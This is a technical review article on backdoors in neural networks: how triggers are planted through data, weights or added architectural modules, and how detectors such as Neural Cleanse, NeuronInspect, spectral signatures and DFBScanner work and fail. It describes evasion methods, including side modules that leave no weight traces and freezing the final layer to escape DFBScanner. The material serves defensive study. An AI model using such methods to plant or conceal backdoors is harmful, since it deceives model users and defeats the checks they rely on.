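# Why backdoor detectors miss modules inserted into neural networks, and how detectors are tested

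## Backdoors, inserted modules and what an inspector can see

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network performs about as well as a clean one, so the usual check, measuring accuracy on test examples, does not reveal the backdoor.

The threat exists because few people who use neural networks build their own from scratch. They download a finished model from a public repository, or pay another company to train one, and then adapt it. Researchers have devised many ways to check such models before use. Most look for traces that training on tampered data leaves in the network's weights (the numerical parameters learned during training) or in its internal responses. But an attacker who adds a small module to the network's structure and leaves the original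 weights unchanged may leave no such traces.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard early example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They took a network that finds US traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the training images, put a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the signs, relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the mixture. On clean images its accuracy averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images, so a customer who tested it on ordinary photographs would very likely have accepted it. But it labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the team photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

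In that case the attacker worked through the training data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, explains that a backdoor can be carried by the data, the weights or the structure. An attacker can edit the weights of a finished model directly instead of poisoning its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, describes one such edit to language models of up to 6 billion parameters. It needed only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts, and it often worked on nearly every triggered input.

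A network's structure is the set of operations it performs and the connections between them. The computational graph is the full description of this structure. A structural insertion adds operations or connections to the graph. The host model is the ordinary network the attacker adds them to.

Someone who receives a finished model can usually inspect only two of the three carriers, the weights and the structure. Poisoned data normally stay with whoever trained the model, and only their effect on the weights arrives with it. A method made for inspecting the weights may not work on the structure, and vice versa.

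### The general form of a backdoor

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, write a backdoored model in a simplified form that covers both cases:

y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x)), with h(x) between 0 and 1.

Here x is the input and y is the output, which for a classifier is a list of probabilities, one for each label. The function f is the normal model, h recognises the trigger, and g supplies the attacker's output. Suppose f gives a stop sign probabilities of 0.97 for "stop", 0.02 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for "warning", while g always gives "speed limit" a probability of 1. If the sign has no sticker, h is 0, so the first term is 0 and y equals f(x). Adding a sticker changes h to 1, which makes the second term 0, and the answer is "speed limit" whatever f outputs.

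Values of h between the two extremes blend the outputs. A recogniser that responds weakly to inputs without the trigger therefore slightly disturbs the model's normal answers. This is bad for the attacker because it lowers the model's accuracy and may attract attention. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) treat this as a defect of the recogniser and use the term "faint detections" for outputs that are close to "trigger" or "no trigger" but match neither exactly.

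A model trained on poisoned data learns both h and g implicitly, as Tang and colleagues put it, in the same weights used for the normal task, rather than as separate modules. Gu and colleagues found some evidence of this. They first tried their attack on a small network that reads handwritten digits, and found filters in its first layer that had specialised in the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present, so something close to h had formed among neurons that served the normal task.

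In a structural insertion, h and g are separate parts of the network. Gu and colleagues started with a design like this, in which one network classifies the image, a second detects the trigger, and a merging layer selects which result to pass on. They set it aside because the customer in their scenario specifies the architecture and gets back only weights, so an attacker couldn't add a second network. Instead, they used poisoning to fit the same function into the fixed architecture. Their reason for rejecting the design doesn't apply when someone downloads a complete model, including its architecture.

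Structural insertions come in several kinds:

- A side module is a small separate network that runs next to the host model and whose output merges with the host's at the end; this is the design of Tang and colleagues.
- Logic in the architecture code builds the recogniser into the model's definition out of ordinary operations, which is how Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, made a backdoor that can survive retraining of the weights.
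- A branch can enter when software exports the model to another format or compiles it into machine code, and the one that Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, added with a compiler is absent from the training data, the weights and the model's source code.
- A gated change to an internal representation adds a fixed vector to one of the host's hidden layers whenever a trigger word appears, as Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, did with models that process images and text together.

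The general equation fits a side module closely but fits the other designs less well. The backdoor of Bober-Irizar and colleagues doesn't supply a chosen answer. When the trigger appears, it pushes large values into the middle of the network, and the prediction becomes close to a random guess. In the steering design of Briglia and colleagues, the hidden layer's normal value φ(x) becomes φ(x) + s·T(x), where s is the fixed vector and T(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. T corresponds to h, but there is no separate g, because the host's own later layers turn the shifted value into the output the attacker wants. An inspector who searches the graph for a second network would find one in the side-module design, but only a trigger check and an addition in the steering design.

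Two unrelated papers from 2020 use the name "TrojanNet". Tang and colleagues use it for their added module. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *TrojanNet*, since retitled *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, add nothing to the network's structure. They train one set of weights to perform a public task in their normal order and a hidden task when shuffled with a secret key. This lowers accuracy only slightly. A standard image network that carried four tasks in this way scored 93.8% on one of them, compared with 94.5% when trained on that task alone. Someone who holds the key has to rearrange the weights to activate the hidden network, which no pattern in an input can do.

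The survey by Childress and colleagues confuses the two meanings of "TrojanNet". It describes TrojanNet in one place as a hidden classifier that a tiny pixel pattern triggers, and in another as a set of keyed weight permutations, citing the same reference for both. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for any backdoored network. A claim that a detector "fails on TrojanNet" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning is intended.

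### What a defender may hold

Detection methods differ widely in what they require of the defender. The minimum is query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. With some clean, correctly labelled data, this is enough to measure accuracy, which is all the customer does in the scenario of Gu and colleagues. A defender can't realistically expect to find a well-chosen trigger by chance. Clifford and colleagues calculate that their image trigger has 300 bits of entropy, so a defender who already knew its general style would still need 300 correct yes-or-no guesses to identify it.

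A defender who also has the weights can compute statistics on them, watch the activations inside the network, and work out how the output responds to small changes in the input. Many published detectors assume access to the weights and a set of clean data, including both detectors that Tang and colleagues tested their module against. Clean data are not always available for a downloaded model, so Wang and colleagues designed one detector for a defender with very few clean samples and another for a defender with none.

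A defender with access to the source code or the computational graph can inspect the network's structure directly. Langford and colleagues assume a fairly careful user who reads the model's definition for obvious violations, such as a condition that tests for one specific input, runs a scanner over the saved model file, keeps the model in a sandbox and tracks its accuracy. Their attacker evades these checks by using only operations that are common in benign networks. Briglia and colleagues assume a less thorough defender, who runs standard benchmarks and gives the repository an ordinary look-over, even though the downloaded package may well include an architecture definition and an exported graph that the defender could inspect.

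What a defender can detect also depends on which version of the graph they have. A model exists first as source code, then perhaps as an exported file, then as compiled machine code, and someone could add something at each step. Clifford and colleagues mapped where in this pipeline an attacker can act and where a defender can look. They concluded that some backdoors, including their own, can only be found reliably at the stage where they enter. For example, a branch added by the compiler can't be found by inspecting the source code, because it isn't there.

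Finally, the defender may have a trusted reference copy. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) proposes that an expert check and sign a model's computational graph, and that the developer publish it with the code so that users can compare their own graph with it. The proposal addresses attacks that tamper with the training code, and the comparison would run at every training step. The same comparison should expose an added branch in a finished model, if someone trustworthy has published that model's graph. Reese and colleagues point out that when an attacker has fine-tuned a public model (trained it a little further), a defender can also subtract the original weights and examine the difference for anything odd. This doesn't work for a model trained from a random starting point, because the defender has no original weights to subtract.

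### Suspect models, suspect inputs and the basic measures

Some detectors check models and others check inputs. Model-level detection checks whether a network contains a backdoor, usually before anyone puts the network to use and without any example of the trigger. Input-level detection runs alongside a working model and checks each input for a trigger as it arrives. It can examine the trigger directly, if there is one, but it must check every input and cannot give any warning before the first attack. TrojAI concentrated on the model level because, as Reese and colleagues explain, many organisations get their models from outside and can see little or nothing of how the supplier trained them.

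In model-level detection, it is hard to define what counts as a backdoor. A network that regularly gets one kind of input wrong may have a backdoor, or it may just be a poor network. Adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes optimised after training to cause an error, can usually cause errors even in a network without a backdoor. From outside, a patch found in this way behaves much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues report that such false alarms were a major issue throughout the programme, and that the competing teams had to build filters to remove them.

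Researchers judge an attack by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the backdoored model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the result the attacker chose. For the stop signs with a yellow square, this rate was 90.3%.

When an attacker wants errors of any kind, success rate has to be defined differently. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) defines it as one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy. For an attack of this kind on traffic signs, it reports a clean accuracy of 85% and a success rate of 99.2%, which implies that the network got fewer than one in a hundred of the triggered signs right. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested a backdoor that cut accuracy on small photographs in ten classes from 80.2% to 10.0%, the level of blind guessing. By the *Fine-Pruning* formula, its success rate is only about 88%. Their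 network without a backdoor also lost a few points of accuracy when the trigger pattern covered part of the image, which the formula would count as a success rate of about 4%. Success rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

A detector is measured by its true positive rate, the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean models it flags. For an input-level detector, these rates are computed over triggered and clean inputs instead. Most detectors produce a score and flag anything above a threshold that the user picks. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen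 clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that the scores separate the two groups completely.

TrojAI first ranked entries by cross-entropy, which treats each score as a probability and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were often right about which models had backdoors but poor at estimating their own certainty, and teams spent much of their time adjusting the probabilities. TrojAI later adopted ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so teams no longer needed to make these adjustments.

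It also doesn't show how many false alarms a user will get at the single threshold they have to choose. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 models in a repository have backdoors, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% at the chosen threshold. The detector will flag 9 of the backdoored models and about 50 clean ones.

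## The case for inspecting weights, gradients and activations

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training data, and nothing in the procedure hides a backdoor. If a few hundred images carry a sticker and the label "speed limit", the sticker predicts the label better than anything else in those images, so training strengthens the network's response to it. Many people who build detectors think this response must leave a trace that an inspector can measure. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) described one such trace as a property of every backdoor attack then known. They argued that anyone wanting an undetectable attack would have to rule out the trace or show that training never produces it.

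A good deal of evidence supports inspecting weights, gradients and activations. Researchers have found traces of backdoors in all three, and they can derive from the mathematics of training why some of these traces should appear. Most of this work is on image classifiers backdoored through poisoned training data.

### Searching for the trigger

A trigger has to send inputs of every kind to the attacker's label and be small enough to escape notice. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turns these two requirements into a test. In a clean network that classifies road signs, it takes a large change to make every kind of sign pass for a speed-limit sign. If the network has a backdoor for that label, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works can be no larger than the trigger. The defender searches for the smallest such change for each label, a process called trigger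 inversion, then checks whether one label requires a much smaller change than the others.

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ is a set of pixel colours the size of the image, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying them to a clean image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For each label t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

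ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's output and ℓ measures how far that output is from label t. The size penalty |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how much size counts against success. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger sent more than 99% of the clean images to label t. The search follows gradients through the network, so the defender needs the weights as well as some clean images.

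This produces one trigger size per label. To find suspiciously small triggers, the method computes the median size, each size's distance from that median, and the median of those distances. A label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the median distance. The constant makes the scaled median distance comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label as backdoored if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

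Suppose a model has ten labels, and the search returns triggers of size 50, 52, 48, 51, 49, 53, 47, 50, 52 and 12. The median is 50. The distances from it are 0, 2, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3, 0, 2 and 38, and their median is 2. The last label's index is 38/(1.4826 × 2), or about 12.8, while no other label's index is much above 1. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would give a weaker signal, because the 12 lowers the mean to 46.4 and raises the standard deviation to 11.6, which puts the last label only about three standard deviations below the mean.

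Results on real models were less extreme. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They had poisoned four themselves, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and the other two were face-recognition models from another group's attack. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The method was less accurate at identifying the affected labels. In a model that recognises 1,283 faces, it flagged 23 clean labels along with the backdoored one.

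The search also produces a working trigger, which is better evidence than a score. In the traffic-sign model, the recovered mask had a size of 14.7, compared with 16 for the attacker's white square, and lay in the same corner. In one of the other group's face models, the recovered trigger had a size of only 311, compared with 3,481 for the attacker's, and lay in a different part of the image. All the recovered triggers, including this one, worked on more than 97.5% of images and strongly activated the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor. The defender therefore doesn't need to find the attacker's own pattern, only a small one that sets off the same behaviour.

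Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. But it is slow, taking 5.2 hours on a face model with 1,283 labels. Running the full search only on the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the rest reduced this to 1.3 hours.

The method also assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on inputs from most or all of the other labels, and that most labels are clean, since otherwise the median will not describe a clean label. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, ran Neural Cleanse on 1,200 backdoored image classifiers. Many of these had triggers that spread faintly over the whole image or changed from one input to the next. The method caught all 20 of the digit models, whose triggers were simple patches, but only 53% of the models that sort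 small photographs into ten classes and 54% of the traffic-sign models. It also flagged 14% of the clean models.

### Heatmaps of clean images

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) looks for the same kind of shortcut without reconstructing the trigger. It uses saliency heatmaps, which show how strongly a small change to each pixel would raise the network's score for a given label. The defender can compute a heatmap for any label. For a clean photograph of a yield sign, for example, the heatmap for "speed limit" shows which pixels would push the network towards that wrong answer. Huang and colleagues kept only the pixels that raised the score. They found that in a backdoored network, the heatmap for the attacker's label tends to highlight the same compact area across images, even though none of them contains the trigger.

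They turned this observation into three numbers for each label:

- Sparseness is the sum of the heatmap's values, which is low if only a small area lights up.
- Smoothness measures how abruptly neighbouring values change, so a compact patch scores lower than scattered pixels.
- Persistence compares the heatmaps of several images, after reducing each to "on" and "off" pixels, and counts the pixels on which they disagree.

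All three should be unusually low for the attacker's label. The method takes their weighted sum, then computes an anomaly index as Neural Cleanse does, again with a threshold of 2. On one backdoored traffic-sign model, the combined score gave an index of 4.03 and flagged only the correct label. Sparseness and smoothness each missed the backdoor when used alone. Persistence found it but also flagged two clean labels, so most of the signal seems to come from persistence.

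The advantage over trigger inversion is clearest for large triggers. Huang and colleagues tested two trigger patterns, each in two corners of the image. At 14 by 14 pixels, Neural Cleanse missed all four combinations, with indices from 1.42 to 1.89, while NeuronInspect detected all four, with indices from 3.54 to 3.66. NeuronInspect also narrowly detected a faint trigger that covered the whole image, with an index of 2.24. It took 54 seconds per traffic-sign model, compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse.

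The results include only two clean models, a digit model with an index of 1.77 and a traffic-sign model with an index of 1.34, which are too few to establish a false positive rate. Huang and colleagues also used different weights in the sum for digits and for traffic signs. A defender with an unfamiliar kind of model would have to choose these weights without knowing what a backdoor in that model looks like.

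### Traces in the training examples

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples in it. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a backdoored network gives a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons. It recognises the speed-limit sign by its ordinary features, but labels the stop sign based on the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. This difference should appear in the last hidden layer, just before the network chooses a label.

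The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it, and records the activations of that layer. For each label, the defender compresses the activations to ten numbers per example and splits the examples into two clusters. Even clean data gets split in two, so the defender still has to check whether one of the clusters is poisoned. The most reliable check that Chen and colleagues tried was to train a second network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If the second network classifies most of them as "stop" although their training label was "speed limit", someone has probably tampered with them.

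When 10% of the handwritten-digit data was poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw images in the same way reached only 58.6%, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. Chen and colleagues think this separation is hard to avoid, because the network must still tell clean stop signs from clean speed-limit signs. A stop sign with a sticker looks mostly like a stop sign, so its activations stay close to those of other stop signs. The method also worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label, although the merged digits might have formed clusters of their own.

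Tran and colleagues used a different statistic on similar data. For all the training examples with a given label, they take the network's internal representation R(x), subtract the average, and find the direction v along which the examples vary most. The outlier score of an example is

τ = ((R(x) − average)·v)²

A group of poisoned examples that sits apart from the rest increases the data's variance in the group's direction, so v tends to point towards the group and its members get high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network.

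They also proved a condition that guarantees the method works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples under a label, and let σ² bound the variance of each group, clean and poisoned, in every direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold along v separates nearly all of the poisoned examples from nearly all of the clean ones. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart with 5% poisoned, and about 24σ apart with 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with less separation. Still, it suggests that small amounts of poison are harder to find, and they can be enough for an attacker. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models that process program code, reports attacks that succeeded every time with 1% of the training data poisoned.

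Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by adding 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones under one label. In most runs the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. The exceptions fit the view that a working backdoor leaves a trace. The method missed 57 poisoned images in one run and 24 in another, but the backdoors in those runs had worked only 74% and 83% of the time before the removal. When the backdoor had worked almost every time, the method usually missed one image or none. Even in the run with 57 left, retraining cut the success rate to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% measured on the same triggered images for a network trained on clean data.

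Both methods need the poisoned examples, which rarely come with a downloaded model. Huang and colleagues set activation clustering aside as impractical for this reason. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can change part of the data but does not control the training or the finished model.

The clusters may also depend on how the backdoor arose. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes trigger-like patterns in unpoisoned networks. Activation clustering gave overlapping scores to sets of clean images and sets that also included images with these patterns, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones. So an input pattern can work like a trigger without producing separate clusters. The clusters that Chen and colleagues found seem to come from training on mislabelled examples.

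### Neurons that respond to the trigger

In the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues, a few groups of neurons became active only when the sticker was present. *Fine-Pruning* uses this pattern to repair a network without first checking it for a backdoor. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes these neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen by a set amount.

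The first neurons the defender removes respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so nothing changes. The next ones respond mainly to the trigger, so removing them sharply lowers the attack success rate while accuracy holds. After that, the defender starts removing neurons that the normal task needs. Stopping once accuracy had dropped by about four percentage points reduced the success rate from 99% to 0% for a backdoor in face recognition, from 77% to 13% in speech recognition, and from 98% to 35% in traffic-sign recognition.

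Pruning depends on the trigger having its own neurons. *Fine-Pruning* showed that an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons as the normal task. The paper's method, fine-pruning, therefore follows pruning with a short period of retraining on clean data. In some cases this reduced the attack's success rate to 0% while lowering accuracy by only 0.4 points, but Wang, Yao and colleagues found that it quickly reduced the accuracy of their traffic-sign model. Fine-pruning may make a network safer, but it doesn't show whether someone had tampered with it.

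Artificial brain stimulation (ABS), another method from 2019, does try to decide whether a network has a backdoor. The defender feeds in clean images, sets a single neuron to a range of activation levels, and watches the output. If raising the neuron's activation pushes the output towards the same label whatever the images contain, that neuron is suspect. The defender then searches for an input pattern that activates it, and tests whether the pattern works as a trigger. ABS can find a backdoor that has no dormant neurons, because it tests how a neuron affects the output rather than how often it is active. It assumes that one neuron, or a few, can switch the backdoor on, so an attack that needs many neurons at once, each with a small effect, would be harder to find.

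### Statistics of the weights

Unlike the methods described so far, weight analysis treats a network's parameters as data, without running the network. One TrojAI team, from the International Computer Science Institute, computed simple statistics for each layer or each channel of a layer: the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the spread, the skew, measures of a weight matrix's size, and its singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The team trained a standard classifier, such as a random forest, to tell backdoored models from clean ones using these statistics.

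A detector of this kind is a meta-classifier, a model whose inputs are other models. It learns from a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored, so it needs no theory of what a backdoor looks like. Its features can also come from a model's behaviour. Yu and colleagues mention one method that judges a model by its responses to "universal litmus patterns", a set of specially optimised inputs. Once trained, the meta-classifier can check another model quickly.

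The table gives ROC-AUC for the team's detector in seven TrojAI rounds. The last column gives the result of a simpler method, logistic regression on the individual weights, for the four rounds where Reese and colleagues report it.

| Round | Task of the models | Weight statistics | Logistic regression on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection I | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
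| 14 | Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 17 | Malware detection II | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Malware detection III | 0.72 | – |

In five of the seven rounds, statistics that ignore what the network does were enough to rank a backdoored model above a clean one at least 95% of the time. This strongly supports the idea that training leaves a mark. The two low scores are harder to interpret. Backdoors in object-detection models can be found, since logistic regression reached 0.96 in an earlier round with that task and another detector scored 0.93 in round 13. The low score in the third malware round is more surprising, because the same approach had been nearly perfect on the first two. Its probabilities in that round were also poor. Its cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes, was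 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model.

Reese and colleagues report that detection gets worse as models grow, even when the dataset and type of trigger stay the same. They attribute this to the number of spare weights. A small network has few, so a backdoor has to change some of them by a lot. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to the same effect, and each is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Task difficulty also matters, because a network that needs all its capacity for a hard task has little left for a backdoor, while many weights in a network far too large for its task could change without harm.

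Part of the decline with model size may come from a shortage of example models, because a larger model yields more features and a meta-classifier with more features needs more examples to learn from. A defender could fix this in principle, though training thousands of large models would be expensive. Backdoors also seem easier to detect in some network designs than in others, regardless of size.

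When every model in a collection started from the same public model, their weights line up, so the meta-classifier can compare the same weight across all of them. The weights of models trained from random starting points don't line up, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. One remedy is to sort the weights within each block by value before comparing them. Sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers trained from scratch, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a traffic-sign model of a different design. For one group of models that shared a starting point, it lowered ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, because sorting discards the weights' positions, which had carried the information.

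### The final layer

Some weight methods look only at the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each label. Reese and colleagues describe a version from the University of California, San Diego, that adds up the weights for each label and applies a standard test for a single outlier. A backdoored network must give the attacker's label a high score on almost any input that contains the trigger. In common designs, the features that reach the last layer are never negative, so making a label's weights more positive is an easy way to raise its score on many different inputs.

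Yu and colleagues found that this signal is real but unreliable. The method, which they call DQ, caught 64% of the backdoors in their test models and flagged 11% of the clean ones. They analyzed how training changes the last layer to learn why DQ fails and what else to measure.

The layer computes a score for each label i,

zᵢ = wᵢ·f(x) + bᵢ

where f(x) is the vector of features, wᵢ is the label's weight vector and bᵢ is its bias, a constant that the layer adds whatever the input. Call the attacker's label t, and suppose that the trigger shifts the features by δ. For the backdoor to work, t has to beat every other label j on triggered inputs by some margin Δ:

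(wₜ − wⱼ)·f(x) + (wₜ − wⱼ)·δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) ≥ Δ

The first term usually favours the correct label, so training has to make up the difference with the other two. Early on, the network gives t a low probability p on triggered inputs. Each training step then moves wₜ in the direction of the triggered features, by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and also raises bₜ. If the trigger shifts the features by a large δ, training can satisfy the inequality by making wₜ larger along δ, which raises the average weight for t, and DQ can detect that increase. If δ is small, making wₜ larger along δ has little effect, and training may adjust a few components of wₜ or raise the bias instead. In one of their examples, the average weights looked normal but the attacker's label had the largest bias.

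Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore takes many measurements of each label's weights and bias. It uses no images and does not run the network. It starts from twelve basic indicators, including the mean, the variance, the length of the weight vector, the bias, and how far the vector's direction differs from those of the other labels. It then adds several ways of measuring how far a label stands out on each, for a total of 62, and keeps the indicators that work best for a particular dataset and network design. The scanner averages these into one score per label and compares the resulting profile with the average profile of clean models. If the two differ too much, it reports a backdoor and names the label with the highest score as the target.

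The test set was unusually large, with 5,124 backdoored and 382 clean image classifiers. It covered four datasets, twelve network designs and twenty kinds of trigger. The attacks used three methods of injection:

- data poisoning, as in the work of Gu and colleagues;
- manipulation of the training process, which was the approach in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*;
- bit-flips, which alter individual bits of the stored weights while a model is in use.

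All three change the weights of a network and leave its structure alone.

On a subset of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of the backdoored models and flagged two clean ones (0.95%). It took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored models and all 382 clean ones, it caught 97.22% of the backdoored models but flagged 16 clean ones (4.19%). The larger set gives the better estimate of the false positive rate. In a separate test, it caught all 40 models with bit-flip backdoors and flagged none of the 20 clean models.

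The detector did worse than its average on some networks. On CIFAR-10, it found 66% of the backdoors in a small six-layer network and 80% in VGG16, an older design. Yu and colleagues think that when a network ends in several fully connected layers, the anomaly spreads across them and the last layer shows less of it.

Yu and colleagues also tuned DFBScanner's indicators and thresholds for each combination of dataset and network design, using another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. When they tuned it on a random half of the attacks, it still caught at least 88% of backdoored models on every dataset, so its success did not depend solely on having been tuned on the attacks it would face. They also tested it without reference models for setting the threshold, by looking for the models least like the rest in collections of many clean models and a few backdoored ones. It found nearly all of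 the backdoored models and flagged at most one clean model on each dataset. This approach suits a repository that hosts many models of the same kind, but a customer with a single download would have nothing to compare it with.

An attacker who knows about DFBScanner can evade it much more often. Yu and colleagues trained a clean network, froze its final layer, and then trained a backdoor into the earlier layers. DFBScanner caught 11.7% of these models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The evasion lowered clean accuracy by two to three points and attack success by eight to nine. Yu and colleagues suggest that the defender would then have to inspect the earlier layers, which is slower, but they did not test this. The result is consistent with their equation. With the last layer fixed, training can still satisfy the inequality by changing δ, the shift that the trigger causes in the features,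 which DFBScanner doesn't measure.

The table below lists what each family of detectors measures, what it assumes about the backdoor, and what the defender must have.

| Detector family | Quantity measured | Assumption | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion (Neural Cleanse) | Size of the smallest change that sends all inputs to a label | The trigger is small and works on most inputs; most labels are clean | Weights, gradients, clean inputs |
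| Saliency features (NeuronInspect) | Spread, smoothness and persistence of each label's heatmap | The target label's heatmap highlights the trigger's location even on clean images | Weights, gradients, clean inputs |
| Activation clustering | Separation of one label's training examples into two groups | Poisoned and clean examples activate the last hidden layer differently | Model and poisoned training set |
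| Spectral signatures | Each training example's distance from the average along the main direction of variation | Poisoned examples shift the average far enough | Model and poisoned training set |
| Fine-pruning (repair only) | Average activation of each neuron on clean inputs | Backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs | Weights the defender can edit, clean inputs |
| Artificial brain stimulation | Change in the output when one neuron's activation rises | One neuron or a few can switch the backdoor on | Weights, activations, clean inputs |
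| Meta-classifiers | Patterns in weights or responses that separate known clean and backdoored models | The suspect model and its backdoor resemble the examples | Many labelled models, plus weights or query access |
| Weight statistics (TrojAI) | Size, spread and singular values of the weights in each layer | The backdoor changes the weights by more than normal variation | Weights and labelled models |
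| Final-layer analysis (DFBScanner) | Each label's weights and bias in the last layer | The backdoor leaves an anomaly in the last layer | Last-layer weights; reference models for tuning |

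## The case that an inserted module leaves these detectors nothing to measure

The detectors in the table above look for changes that an attacker made to the network while adding the backdoor. Descriptions of them often state the assumption that such changes exist. Reese and colleagues introduce weight analysis by saying that attackers typically embed a backdoor by modifying parameters across various layers. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), whose method works on finished models, makes the stronger claim that without the training set, the only evidence of a backdoor is its effect on the trained weights.

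A separate module leaves no such imprint on the host. The claim that this defeats detectors rests mainly on an experiment Tang and colleagues published in 2020.

### The experiment

Tang and colleagues' module is a network of 32 neurons, with about 0.01% as many parameters as the image classifier VGG16. It reads one 4-by-4-pixel patch of the image. The triggers are patterns of dark and light pixels, like scraps of a QR code, and each can select a different label. They trained the module to recognise these patterns and to output zero for everything else, including random patches of photographs. When they tested it on patches from five datasets, all its outputs stayed below 0.0001 at least 99.85% of the time.

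They attached the module to four image classifiers, and gave every label in each classifier its own trigger:

| Task | Labels infected | Accuracy before | Points of accuracy lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.0% | 0.0 | 100% |
| Faces from videos | 1,283 | 98.2% | 0.0 | 100% |
| Faces of public figures | 83 | 87.9% | 0.1 | 100% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 93.7% | 0.1 | 100% |

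For comparison, they put backdoors into the first three classifiers with two poisoning methods, one of them the method of Gu and colleagues. Infecting a single label this way lowered accuracy by between 0.16 and 3.4 points. Poisoning also worked poorly with several labels at once. On traffic signs, the Gu method's success rate fell from 97.4% with one infected label to 52.3% with eight.

Tang and colleagues then ran Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect on the traffic-sign models. Both detectors gave the two poisoned models an anomaly index above the usual threshold of 2, and gave the model with the module a score close to that of a clean model.

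This test covers only two detectors and one dataset. But Tang and colleagues also explain why the detectors should fail, and their explanation applies to any detector that relies on gradients.

### Why the gradient disappears

Both detectors rely on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the pixels change. Tang and colleagues work out the gradient of their general equation, y = gh + f(1 − h), with the host f, the trigger recogniser h and the attacker's output g. With a prime to mark each gradient, the product rule gives

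y′ = g′h + h′g + f′(1 − h) − h′f

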